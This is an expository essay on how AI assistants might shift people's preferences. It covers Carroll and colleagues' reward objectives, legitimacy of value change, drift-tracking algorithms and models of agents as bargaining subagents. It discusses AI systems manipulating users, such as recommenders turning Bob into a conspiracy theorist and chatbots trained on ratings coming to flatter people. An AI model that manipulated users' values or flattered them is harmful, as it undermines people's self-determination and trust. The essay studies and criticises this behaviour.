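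Suppose Ruth, at twenty, has an assistant that plans two steps ahead. If it leaves her alone, she plays the cello at both steps, which is worth 5 each time. If it uses the first step to shift her preferences towards wetlands, that step is worth 0. At the second step she then works on a marsh, which is worth 1 by her old preferences and 12 by her new ones. By her old preferences, leaving her alone scores 5 + 5 = 10 and shifting her preferences scores 0 + 1 = 1. By the preferences she holds at each step, leaving her alone still scores 10, but shifting her preferences scores 0 + 12 = 12.

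### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. To apply them all to Ruth, we assume that her preferences would stay the same without the assistant, and that her new preferences would value each step of cello playing at 2 and the step spent shifting her preferences at 0.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Leave her alone | Shift her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she holds at that step | 10 | 12 |
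| Final reward | Those she ends up with | 10 | 12 |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | 10 | 1 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have held without the assistant | 10 | 1 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she holds at that step, with any influence on her preferences forbidden | 10 | Forbidden |
| Myopic reward | Those she holds now, for the next step only | 5 | 0 |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | 10 (old) or 4 (new) | 1 (old) or 12 (new) |
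| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Allowed | Forbidden |

The first two objectives reward shifting her preferences. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks roughly follow the real-time objective, because users click according to the preferences they have at that moment. In one of the paper's examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at 100, so his total rating is positive from the third step. The final-reward objective doesn't even count his first rating. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, since people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. They think this may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

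The initial-reward objective protects Ruth, but it doesn't always prevent an assistant from influencing someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. His assistant should push him into writing under this objective, because his present preferences favor it. He would then hate being a poet, with a reward of −10 per step, but the assistant should keep him at it anyway. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, and using a privileged set of preferences could too. Relying on initial preferences can also hold a person back. If a therapy chatbot learns what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may go on encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

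Planning only one step ahead rules out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded only later. On the real-time objective, if Ruth's assistant plans over H steps, shifting her at the start gets 12 × (H − 1) and leaving her alone gets 5 × H. Leaving her alone is therefore better over one step (5 against 0), but shifting her is better over ten (108 against 50). Carroll and colleagues prove that, when a person can change only once and never change back, a long enough horizon makes the change optimal whenever it leads to a higher average reward per step. But a system that plans one step ahead also ignores later harms. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate click but reduces the user's trust later.

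The constrained objective forbids all influence, and in most of the paper's examples the only optimal policy under it is to do nothing. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, is a little more permissive. A policy must do at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have. From the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved by one reward function without becoming worse by another. If the marsh were worth 11 by Ruth's old preferences instead of 1, both sets of preferences would favour the shift and ParetoUD would allow it. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. The rule in effect gives a veto to every self the system could produce, including selves that only manipulation would produce. The conspiracy theorist Bob might become can therefore block actions that would help him as he is.

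### Legitimate and illegitimate change

The real-time objective can lead a system to cause changes it shouldn't, and the initial-reward objective can lead it to obstruct changes it should allow. Nora Ammann treats these as parts of one problem in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, which argues that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate value change. The argument rests on three premises: human values are malleable, some changes seem problematic while others don't, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change.

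Ammann judges a preference change by how it came about, not by the values it produced. Suppose a man, like Callard's music student, listens to jazz for weeks until he loves it, and a woman comes to love it after a cult subjects her to coercive persuasion and drugs. Both end up loving jazz, but he directed the process and could have stopped it at any time. Someone whose video app gradually gets him obsessed with jazz falls somewhere in between.

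This is hard to turn into a rule. A person may sensibly choose a treatment that she can't interrupt halfway, and welcome the change both before and after it. She may also freely take a medicine that changes her values in a way nobody foresaw. Ammann offers self-determination only as a starting point.

A more personal standard would be whether and how people want their own preferences to change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible preference change from manipulation and stresses the importance of these preferences about preferences.

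Researchers have also tried to recognise illegitimate change in real conversations with chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes a rubric for telling "value distortion" from genuine development. Signs of distortion include feeling "talked into" a moral position, or adopting the AI's moral framing wholesale and later rejecting it. The user has to connect their regret to the AI's influence, which guards against blaming the AI for changes it didn't cause. But a user who never regretted the change would show none of these signs, however the AI caused it.

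### The ideal of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts that an assistant can handle some changes by aiming at informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if she knew more or had thought harder. This works when the change comes from learning or reflection. It doesn't work for drift, volition (as when someone practises an art in order to come to appreciate it) or transformation by a new way of life, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

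Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the target should be the ideal of a good assistant, not anyone's preferences. A good assistant knows that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better. When the person's values conflict with her immediate requests, it gives priority to her values. It lets those values change through acceptable kinds of exploration, reflection, volition or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. On this account, Alice's assistant might remind her why she had asked it to refuse, ask whether she had changed her mind about her health or was just hungry, and then respect her answer.

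The proposal is more practical than it may sound. When people rate chatbot responses for training, they mostly judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether it serves their own preferences. Developers could collect judgements about good assistance in the same way. People also help friends whose values are changing, even though they have no theory of how to weigh a friend's earlier self against the later one. But the ideal includes the word "acceptable", so somebody still has to judge which changes qualify. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would leave that judgement to agreement among the people affected.

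### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to state such standards as constraints. They split a person's preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. They also track her beliefs separately from her preferences, and the design of the interface separately from the AI's actions. The system tries to improve its estimate of her well-being over a whole trajectory, subject to five constraints:

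- **Inner coherence:** conflict between the layers, added up over time, stays below a limit.
- **Reflective endorsement:** by the preferences she holds at the end, her dissatisfaction with what happened stays below a limit.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences stay close to where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences are not expected to grow.
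- **Empowerment:** the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

Bounded influence has the most explicit formula. Let Δ(t) be the distance between her expected preferences at time t under the system's policy and under the baseline. Every Δ(t) must be at most δ, and their sum at most B. Suppose the weight she gives to short videos would stay at 0.20 under the baseline, but rises to 0.25, 0.32 and 0.40 with the system. The distances are 0.05, 0.12 and 0.20, which add up to 0.37, so the policy exceeds a budget of B = 0.3. The formula uses δ to limit her distance from the baseline, so it permits a sudden jump of size δ, although Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change. Because the formula compares expected preferences, it might count a policy equally likely to push her hard in either direction as having no influence.

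A thorough manipulation could satisfy most of the other constraints. If the assistant changed all of Ruth's layers together and told her nothing false, she would be coherent, no worse informed, and pleased with the result. Preventing this would then depend mostly on bounded influence, and what that constraint rules out depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran think that ParetoUD is too conservative, and they don't always compare the system with inaction. They suggest that the baseline for an educational system could be a human tutor. They also note that if a person's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, comparing the system with no intervention may protect the wrong thing. This is reasonable, but designers who choose a tutor as the baseline have already decided that the changes a tutor brings about are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their framework needs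 further commitments about which changes count as improvements.

### Whether a utility function can decide

The assistant might shift Ruth's preferences in two ways. It might mention that a local group needs volunteers, and she goes along out of curiosity and could stop at any time. Or it might work out when she is lonely and pass on the group's praise at exactly those moments, until she would rather be at the marsh than at home with her cello. The rewards could be the same in both stories: 5 a step for leaving her alone, and 0 followed by 1 or 12 for shifting her. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's example, where a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. We therefore can't use a utility function that depends only on the rewards and preferences to approve of one story and reject the other.

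A function can separate the two stories if the trajectory also records how the change happened. Let U be the real-time score, minus 100 if the change is illegitimate. The first story then scores 12, the second −88, and leaving Ruth alone 10. But somebody had to classify the change in the second story as illegitimate before calculating U. Carroll and colleagues note that a reward function that can depend on the whole history can represent any standard of optimality expressible as a utility over trajectories. A utility function can be fitted to any life for the same reason, so being able to write such a function is no reason to accept the standard it represents.

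Ruth could supply the standard herself. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions assign value to changes from one reward function to another, which DR-MDPs can't yet represent directly. Suppose Ruth at twenty would like to become someone who loves wetlands, and values this at 10. By her old preferences, the first story is now worth 0 + 10 + 1 = 11, slightly more than being left alone. If she also values being manipulated at −50, the second story is worth −39. This is the most promising option because nobody else has to decide which changes are good for her. But it still judges the changes by Ruth's preferences at twenty, and her views about being changed may have come from some earlier influence. Pettigrew's weights would also count her later preferences, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

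Designers also can't avoid the choice by looking for Ruth's one true reward function. Carroll and colleagues doubt that people have one. Even if Ruth did, a machine would have to infer it from biased feedback, and earlier work has shown that learning people's biases along with their preferences is impossible in general. Designers can't ask a fully informed and impartial version of Ruth instead, because no such person exists.

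### Algorithms that follow drifting preferences

Engineers have made more progress on the narrower task of noticing when a user's preferences have changed and adapting to the new ones. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an agent needs feedback after it acts. Suppose a user's preference switches from one option to another at a random point in 100 rounds, and nothing she says beforehand reveals when. Without feedback, the agent's best strategy is to switch halfway through, which makes it wrong about 25 times on average. An agent that learns the right answer from its first mistake is wrong about once. In general, errors grow in proportion to the total number of rounds if the agent gets no feedback, and to the number of preference switches if it does.

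*PREFER* (2026) describes a system that summarises reviews according to what each user cares about. When preferences were stable, the system scored 0.3978 on a measure of how useful its selections were in the last 20 rounds, compared with 0.1007 for a version that never updated. In another test, a simulated user's interest moved steadily from one aspect of a product to another, and the system's estimates followed with a delay. A version that chose evidence partly at random recovered better than one that used no randomness.

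A system that adapts by discarding old data also loses information about preferences that haven't changed. For example, a user who starts to want longer answers still cares about accuracy. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes an algorithm that forgets selectively. It keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user, giving the newest error a weight of 0.7. If the average is 0.1 and the next error is 0.6, the average rises to 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45, and the system starts to explore more. Because the new error is larger than the old average, the system also becomes less certain about the features involved in that prediction, but keeps its confidence about the rest.

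Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on choosing among responses from 21 language models for 1,500 users. They reversed some of the users' preferences partway through. With moderate drift, PEARL scored 4.0 points (out of 100) higher than always choosing the response with the best predicted rating, and 2.5 points higher than the best comparable algorithm. It beat methods that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 points. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always choosing the response with the best predicted rating.

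*BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) considers agents whose instructions may be out of date. The system infers a user's current priorities from recent events and blends them with the stated ones, relying more on the inferred priorities when they are more certain. If the user's stated weight on speed is 0.7, the inferred weight is 0.4 and the system relies on both equally, it uses 0.55. A longer history of events provides more data, but more of that data is stale. By their analysis, if preferences drift eight times as fast, the best length of history falls to about a quarter of what it was. BECON earned more reward than three rival methods on each of eight simulated control tasks with drifting priorities and cost limits. The margin was large for a humanoid robot (4.45 against 3.37 for the next best) and tiny for managing a building's energy (7.08 against 7.03).

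In all three sets of drift experiments, the researchers imposed the change, so they didn't test what happens when a system's own choices alter what its users want. They also measured success by the preferences in force at each moment, the standard under which shifting Ruth scored 12. BECON also partly overrides what the user asks for. This is safe in a simulation, where the researchers know the true priorities, but a real user whose instructions differ from her recent behaviour may be trying to change that behaviour. None of these algorithms distinguishes a preference reached by reflection from one induced by a system, so they would adapt to Ruth's love of the marsh in the same way in both stories.

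## Agents modelled as groups of bargaining parts

Some researchers model a person or an AI system as a group of subagents, each with its own beliefs and goals. They take literally the kind of thing Ruth might have said in her thirties, that part of her wanted to practise the cello and part of her wanted to be out in the wetland with the herons. In such a model, Ruth's values could change because her wetland part gained influence over her cello part, even if neither part changed what it wanted. Shard theory also divides an agent into parts, but these models add that the parts can bargain, bet and break agreements.

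### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about what a group should want. He had societies in mind, but it applies equally to the parts of a person. Suppose that each member's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so do the group's. Suppose also that the group weakly prefers one lottery to another if every member does, and strictly prefers it if at least one of them also does so strictly. (Economists call this the strong Pareto condition.) Then, as Suzuki states the theorem in *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey's Aggregation Theorem*, there are positive weights αᵢ and a constant β such that, for every lottery p,

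U(p) = Σ αᵢ × Uᵢ(p) + β.

The proof starts with two lotteries that give every member the same expected utility. All the members are indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities for the two, and the same is true of the group. This also holds for other odds, with the average weighted by those odds, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant. The Pareto condition makes the weights positive.

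The theorem doesn't determine the weights. As with Ruth's earlier and later selves, the weights mean little until someone puts the members' utilities on a common scale.

Slightly weaker assumptions still give a weighted sum, or something close to one. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if a group violates the Pareto conditions by at most 0.2, its utility function stays within 0.1 of a weighted sum. Members may also have gaps in their preferences, which can be represented by a set of utility functions, much like Bradley's avatars. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon) derives a generalised weighted sum for that case. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) derives a weighted sum for each combination of the members' utility functions, using a Pareto principle that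 still applies when some members reserve judgement.

### Dividing ten cakes

Ngo objected in 2025 that weighted sums leave a merged agent too few options. Suppose Alice and Bob each get one unit of utility per cake, and merge into an agent that divides ten cakes between them. If Alice has weight w and gets x cakes, the merged agent's utility is wx + (1 − w)(10 − x). Alice gets all ten cakes if w is above one half, and Bob gets them all if it is below. At exactly one half, every division is worth 5, so a tiny bribe could decide the division. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for all ten cakes, but no expected utility maximiser strictly prefers a coin toss between two outcomes to both outcomes. The loser of the toss would also be tempted to back out.

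Several commenters replied that the linear utilities cause the problem. If each person's utility is instead the square root of the number of cakes they get, a merged agent with equal weights divides the cakes 5–5. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it divides them in proportion to the squares of the weights, which gives about 6.9 and 3.1. If Alice's utility really is linear, she should be as happy with an even chance of ten cakes as with five for certain. The merged agent might be able to supply eleven cakes by giving them all to whoever turned out to be easier to supply. If each person was equally likely to be the one chosen, both would expect 5.5 cakes and should agree.

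Diminishing returns don't help with all-or-nothing goals. Suppose one machine wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants the same for staples. A merged machine that gave both goals equal weight would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed. If staples had a 51% chance and paperclips 49%, it would always choose staples. The paperclip machine would agree to merge only if a coin flip that both machines trusted first determined the new machine's utility function.

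A more general reply is that Alice and Bob have no reason to accept an inefficient merger, meaning one where an alternative would make one of them better off and neither worse off. If they agree about probabilities and can choose between mergers at random, every efficient merger maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Good bargainers should therefore end up as a single expected utility maximiser, perhaps after choosing at random which one to become.

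Ngo answers that this assumes the parties are honest and keep their word. With square-root utilities and equal weights, Bob could claim that cake matters twice as much to him as it does. The merged agent would then maximise √a + 2√b, where a is Alice's share and b is Bob's, and give him eight cakes. Either party might also leave after learning that the other was going to get everything. Ngo compares this to a marriage in which one spouse makes every decision, taking account of the other's wishes. That might make the couple's decisions most consistent, but few people would hand over that much power, because the spouse in charge would have little incentive to stay considerate.

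One commenter suggested that two machines could jointly supervise the building of a successor that runs code they agreed on, and then give it all their resources. Ngo thinks this would work only if the code contained a utility function that both could read, and a neural network's code does not contain one. Before the inspection, a machine could also make itself really furious about missing cake, like the negotiator that made itself hate receiving less than $80. Another commenter worried that if agents with explicit utility functions can merge more easily, other agents will be under pressure to simplify their values before they understand them.

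The replies are right about ideal bargainers, and the linear cakes are a special case. But a weighted sum only describes the outcome such bargainers would reach, and doesn't explain how parties who can't inspect each other or enforce a deal could reach it. Whether this is a problem for Ruth depends on whether parts of one brain can deceive each other, which nobody in this debate has established.

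### Giving up independence

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of agency, avoids the conclusion of Harsanyi's theorem by rejecting the independence axiom. In his example, a married couple are deciding where to live, and their utilities are as follows.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Garrabrant's rule ranks options by the geometric average of the members' expected utilities. For two members with equal weights, this gives the same ranking as multiplying their expected utilities. Boston scores 4 × 4 = 16 and Atlanta 6 × 1 = 6, so the couple prefer Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, and they would both move there if he got it. With Boston as the fallback, Alice expects 4 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, for a product of 35.2. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice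 expects 4.4 and Bob expects 8.2, for a product of 36.08. They now prefer Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already does well in expectation. This reversal violates independence, since the 80% chance of California is the same either way.

The rule also divides Ngo's linear cakes evenly, because x × (10 − x) is highest when x is 5.

A trader might wait until the job fell through and then charge the couple a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant thinks they would refuse, because they still consider the good life Bob might have had in California. They resemble McClennen's resolute chooser, and Bob ends up in Atlanta partly because of a job he never got. One commenter thinks Bob should pay Alice to accept Boston instead, but Garrabrant assumes that adequate compensation isn't possible. Another points out that an ordinary utility function can represent the couple's choices if "Atlanta after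 losing the job" counts as a different outcome from "Atlanta". That is true, but the same redescription can make almost any choice look consistent.

Philosophers more often question independence because of Allais and Ellsberg preferences, which seem rational but conflict with it. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends the axiom. Garrabrant's example gives a clear reason why a group that cares about fairness might violate it, but he has not derived his rule from axioms that such a group would have to accept, and he says his work on the subject lacks a solid theoretical grounding.

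### Influence that follows successful prediction

Harsanyi's theorem also needs the members to agree about probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, analysed the case where they don't. In their example, a robot divides one cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet.

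No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, she gets the cake whatever its colour. If it is below one third, Bob does, and in between the robot splits it. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy evaluates each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. It also multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot has observed since. If both start at 0.5, a red cake raises Alice's weight to

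0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

and she gets all of it. If the parties share the same beliefs, their weights never change, and Harsanyi's sum returns.

On this model, Ruth's values change when influence shifts between her parts. Suppose her cello part starts with a weight of 0.8 and her wetland part with 0.2, or odds of 4 to 1. The cello part assigns a probability of 0.3 to an evening's practice being dull, and the wetland part assigns 0.4. Each dull evening multiplies the odds by 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, and each absorbing one multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.17. Five dull evenings in a row would bring the odds down to about 0.95 to 1. Many small disappointments can therefore add up, which Strohmaier and Messerli's test doesn't allow because it considers one experience at a time.

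But under this rule, a part gains power by predicting well, whatever it wants. If the wetland part were better at forecasting rain, it would gain power over Ruth's evenings. The rule also explains changes in Ruth using parts whose own values never change. And the whole group still fits the standard model, because Critch and Russell show that an efficient policy is optimal for a single agent who thinks a hidden coin has decided which party's world and utility function are real. This agent is close to Dewey's value learner, except that the weights come from a bargain and its bets and are not evidence about which values are right.

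The result also requires demanding assumptions. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) explains that the parties must know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. They must also honour the deal after losing a bet, so Ngo's worry about reneging applies here as well.

### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency* (2024) models an agent's goals as self-interested subagents. They bargain with each other and with a further goal of making the agent's goals more systematic. Outside pressures affect their bargaining positions but don't dominate the result. A simple early goal can keep some influence after smarter subagents appear if it locked that influence in earlier. For example, the part of Ruth that wants to play the cello might have permanently secured one evening a week. It isn't clear what would make such a deal binding,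 since Ruth could later see that she knew less when she made it. Ngo suggests that someone who breaks her past selves' commitments has little reason to expect her future selves to keep hers. He calls his whole account speculative.

In 2025 he suggested that subagents should bargain over procedures rather than particular outcomes, because they can't foresee every choice they will face. A familiar procedure is "I cut, you choose", under which even a greedy person does best by cutting the cake evenly. Ruth's parts could agree that the cello part decides about evenings and the wetland part about weekends. If someone then invited her to join a choir on Saturdays, which neither part had considered, the wetland part would decide.

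Ngo proposes a different procedure for each of an agent's main tasks:

- **Prediction markets for beliefs.** A share in "herons will nest this spring" pays 1 if they do. If the price is 0.5, a subagent that thinks the probability is 0.7 expects to make 0.2 on each share, so it buys, and the price rises. The price serves as the whole agent's belief. A subagent can't gain influence just by sounding confident, because it loses money when it is wrong.
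- **Auctions for actions.** A complex plan needs control of many things at once, so one subagent has to take charge. Subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward. A subagent that bids 8 for a plan that earns 6 loses 2, so it has no reason to exaggerate.
- **Voting for values.** No later observation settles which values were right, so a market would have nothing to pay out on. Ngo suggests a random ballot, in which each subagent's favourite wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

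Random ballots can encourage compromise. Suppose the cello part has 60% of the votes and the wetland part has 40%. Each rates its own favourite at 10 and the other's at 0, and both rate playing the cello at the wetland's open day at 7. If each votes for its favourite, the cello part's expected score is 6 and the wetland part's is 4. If both vote for the open day, each gets 7. But as Ngo admits, a subagent may also start from an extreme position to win more concessions.

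Ngo's coalitional agency hypothesis is that expected utility maximisers that bargained ideally over procedures would in many cases settle on something like this combination of markets, auctions and voting. He cites Critch's work as support, because efficient parties in it bet their influence on their predictions. That is some evidence for the markets, but little for the auctions or voting.

### Active inference and goal-models

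Ngo reached the same mechanism from the opposite starting point, by modifying active inference, a neuroscience theory that treats goals as a kind of belief. The brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs. When a prediction conflicts with an input, the brain can revise the prediction or act to make it come true. A goal is a prediction so rigid that acting is easier than revising it. On this account, Ruth picks up her bow because her brain firmly predicts that she will be holding it.

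Active inference represents a goal as a probability distribution over outcomes, and the logarithm of each probability can serve as a utility. If Ruth's distribution gives 0.6 to practising, 0.3 to the marsh and 0.1 to television, their utilities are about −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. If we ignore the value of gathering information, such an agent maximises expected utility. Ngo complains that active inference doesn't explain how goals within one agent compete, so he adds the markets, auctions and votes.

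Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (February 2026) draws another consequence from treating goals and beliefs alike. If a goal-model is the same type of thing as a model of the world, it makes sense to ask how far apart the two are and to move one towards the other. Ngo calls goal-models "local but deep" and contrasts them with the "global but shallow" utility function. An architect's ideal of a cathedral, for example, is most useful as a guide when the cathedral is already nearly right. Ngo compares pursuing such a goal to steering a rocket by repeatedly correcting its course, without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

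Steering works less well far from the goal. A schoolgirl who wants to run a large company can't just correct her course towards it, and has to choose between plans. Ngo suggests that people choose the plans that best fit their identities, such as "I'm a good person", and that maintaining an identity is also a kind of steering. When a commenter asked where identities come from, he answered that people prefer those that fit their earlier identities, and that this chain goes back to what the brain's chemistry rewarded.

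Another commenter offered the decision transformer as a working toy model. This neural network learns to predict records of play, then predicts what a player who goes on to win would do next. It has no utility function and plays reasonably well, but it doesn't reliably choose the best move. Suppose the records show that move A won 90 of the 150 games in which it was chosen, and move B won 10 of 12. Since 90% of the winners chose A, the network will usually choose A, even though B won about 83% of the time and A won 60%. Ngo leaves open how the partial models inside a goal-model reach agreement when they conflict.

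### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit (2024) asks for a mathematical theory that covers both companies made of people and people made of parts. The theory should describe the whole and its parts as the same type of object, so one in which agents vote and produce a contract would not qualify. It should also represent beliefs and goals, and be able to express real situations, such as a company gaining power at its employees' expense or a person treating her own conflicting desires kindly. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Kulveit counts a group as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps predict what it does.

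A commenter uses a small example to show that two agents can each act for a purpose without acting for a shared one. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. Each might have a reason to toss, such as stopping an opponent from guessing the choice. But if both toss, they can't be doing so for a shared purpose. The expected utility of two tosses is the average over the four possible results, which is never higher than the utility of the best result, and the pair could have chosen that result directly.

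Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, make Dennett's test precise by treating a group as one agent if a simpler model with a single goal-directed agent correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the group. Their proof covers a common machine-learning design that pairs an actor with a critic. The actor tries to get high scores from the critic, and the critic tries to predict rewards. In a one-step problem, the pair behaves like a single agent that aims at reward, even though neither part does.

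They also simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on pollution levels. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. Under a voting system that gives citizens no reason to vote dishonestly, their error was 95% lower than if they had assumed that nothing would change. Under median voting it was 89% lower. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error was 9% higher.

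Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, meet Kulveit's demand for a single type of object by treating both the whole and its parts as probability distributions over outcomes. They combine the parts by logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …,

where the weights βᵢ add up to 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since each part's utility is the logarithm of its probability, this adds the parts' utilities with weights, as Harsanyi's theorem does. A part gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

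Suppose both of Ruth's parts like a walk with a friend best. The cello part gives 0.9 to the walk, 0.08 to practising and 0.02 to the marsh, and the wetland part swaps the last two numbers. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights gives about 0.918 to the walk and 0.041 to each of the others. This raises each part's expected utility from −0.375, its value under the part's own distribution, to −0.360. If Ruth instead tossed a coin to decide which part to follow, which is a form of linear pooling, the walk would stay at 0.9, the others would get 0.05 each, and each part's expected utility would fall to −0.417. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one part better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling can benefit every part, but only if there are at least three outcomes, and for some groups no choice of weights benefits every part.

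"Gaining" has an odd meaning here, because a part's own distribution is not the one that gives it the highest expected utility. The cello part's expected utility, for example, would be −0.105 if the walk were certain. A part can also gain without the smaller parts inside it gaining. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into any number of different parts. As with the utility function that fits any life, we learn nothing about Ruth from the existence of a division into subagents until someone restricts which parts count.

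They also apply their theory to the personas of language models. If training gives more weight to a helpful persona while the model's overall behaviour barely changes, and no similar persona loses weight, then an opposing persona must gain weight. They prove this about their mathematical model and don't claim to have found such personas in a real network.

Both sets of results count against Ngo's random ballot. Without bargaining, the agent just follows a randomly chosen part. This made countries hard to treat as agents in the simulation, and it can't benefit every part in the pooling model. The simulation is weaker evidence than the theorem, since a random choice is hard to predict with any model. Bargaining might avoid these problems by moving all the votes to a compromise, but neither model includes it.

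### What a proof would have to show

Nobody has yet stated the coalitional agency hypothesis precisely enough to prove it. A proof would need to define the procedures that subagents can choose from and what counts as ideal bargaining over them. It would then need to show that a wide range of subagents would choose markets, auctions and votes over alternatives such as maximising a weighted sum of their utilities or putting one subagent in charge. It would also need to show that no subagent could gain later by lying or leaving, and that market prices and vote results predict the whole agent's behaviour well enough to count as its beliefs and goals.

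The hardest problem for this model may be changes in the concepts that beliefs and goals share, a problem Ngo himself raised against expected utility theory. Suppose Ruth's parts had been trading shares in "the site is restored" when the ecologist told her about the miller's dam. The parts would have to agree on what they had been betting on before anyone could pay out on those shares.

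## What measurements show about human and AI values

Psychologists have studied how much people's values change for decades. AI researchers have recently tried similar measurements on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

### Values over a lifetime

Kanwal and Tran base their proposed limits on AI influence partly on a review of research on human values. Surveys across many countries show that values differ between generations and that these differences are closely linked to economic security and stable institutions. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that the conditions of people's early lives shape their core values and that most people keep roughly the same core values afterward, so a society's values change as new generations replace old ones.

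Surveys have trouble separating the effects of age, generation and historical period. Suppose a survey in 2000 scores how much people care about nature, and 20-year-olds average 70 while 60-year-olds average 50. In 2040 the younger group, now 60, still averages 70. One explanation is that the generations differ and ageing has no effect. Another is that ageing from 20 to 60 lowers scores by 20 points, but public events between 2000 and 2040 raised everyone's score by 20. Because birth year plus age always equals the current year, no amount of such data can distinguish the two explanations without a further assumption.

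Studies that follow the same people over time find change within individuals. Personality shifts over adulthood towards more self-control and a longer-term outlook. Adolescents are especially sensitive to novelty and peer approval, and older people care more about close relationships and emotional stability. Some psychologists attribute the change in older people to a sense that they have less time left. If they are right, part of this change may be in derived preferences, since someone with ten years left has less reason to make contacts that will become useful in twenty.

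The answer also depends on which values a researcher asks about. People in many cultures organise their values around a few broad, long-lasting themes, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Ruth might have answered a questionnaire about these themes the same way at twenty and at forty, so a researcher who used it would call her values stable, although her answers about cellos would have changed completely.

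None of these long-term findings separates changed values from new information, because people learn a great deal in twenty years. Short-term findings separate the two better. Hunger and sexual arousal reliably change how impatient people are and how they judge risks, though a hungry person has learned nothing new about the options. She can also predict the effect, so it fails the predictable-drift test. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, 2026) states that test for utilities. If someone is only learning about a fixed utility function, the utility she expects an option to have for her later must equal its utility for her now. Someone defending fixed values can still say that food was always worth more to her when she was hungry. That is plausible for hunger, which comes and goes, but it wouldn't help much in Ruth's case.

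### Liking what one has chosen

Making a choice can also change what a person wants. In the classic experiments, people rated a set of items, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. They tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists explained this as people reducing their discomfort at having given something up, or inferring their tastes from their own behaviour.

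In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the same pattern would appear even if choosing had no effect. Suppose a man values one record at 6 and another at 4, but his ratings are noisy and he rates both at 5. He will probably choose the first. When he rates them again, his ratings will average 6 and 4, so the gap between them will grow from 0 to 2 on average. His choice revealed a difference that noise had hidden in his first ratings, but didn't cause it.

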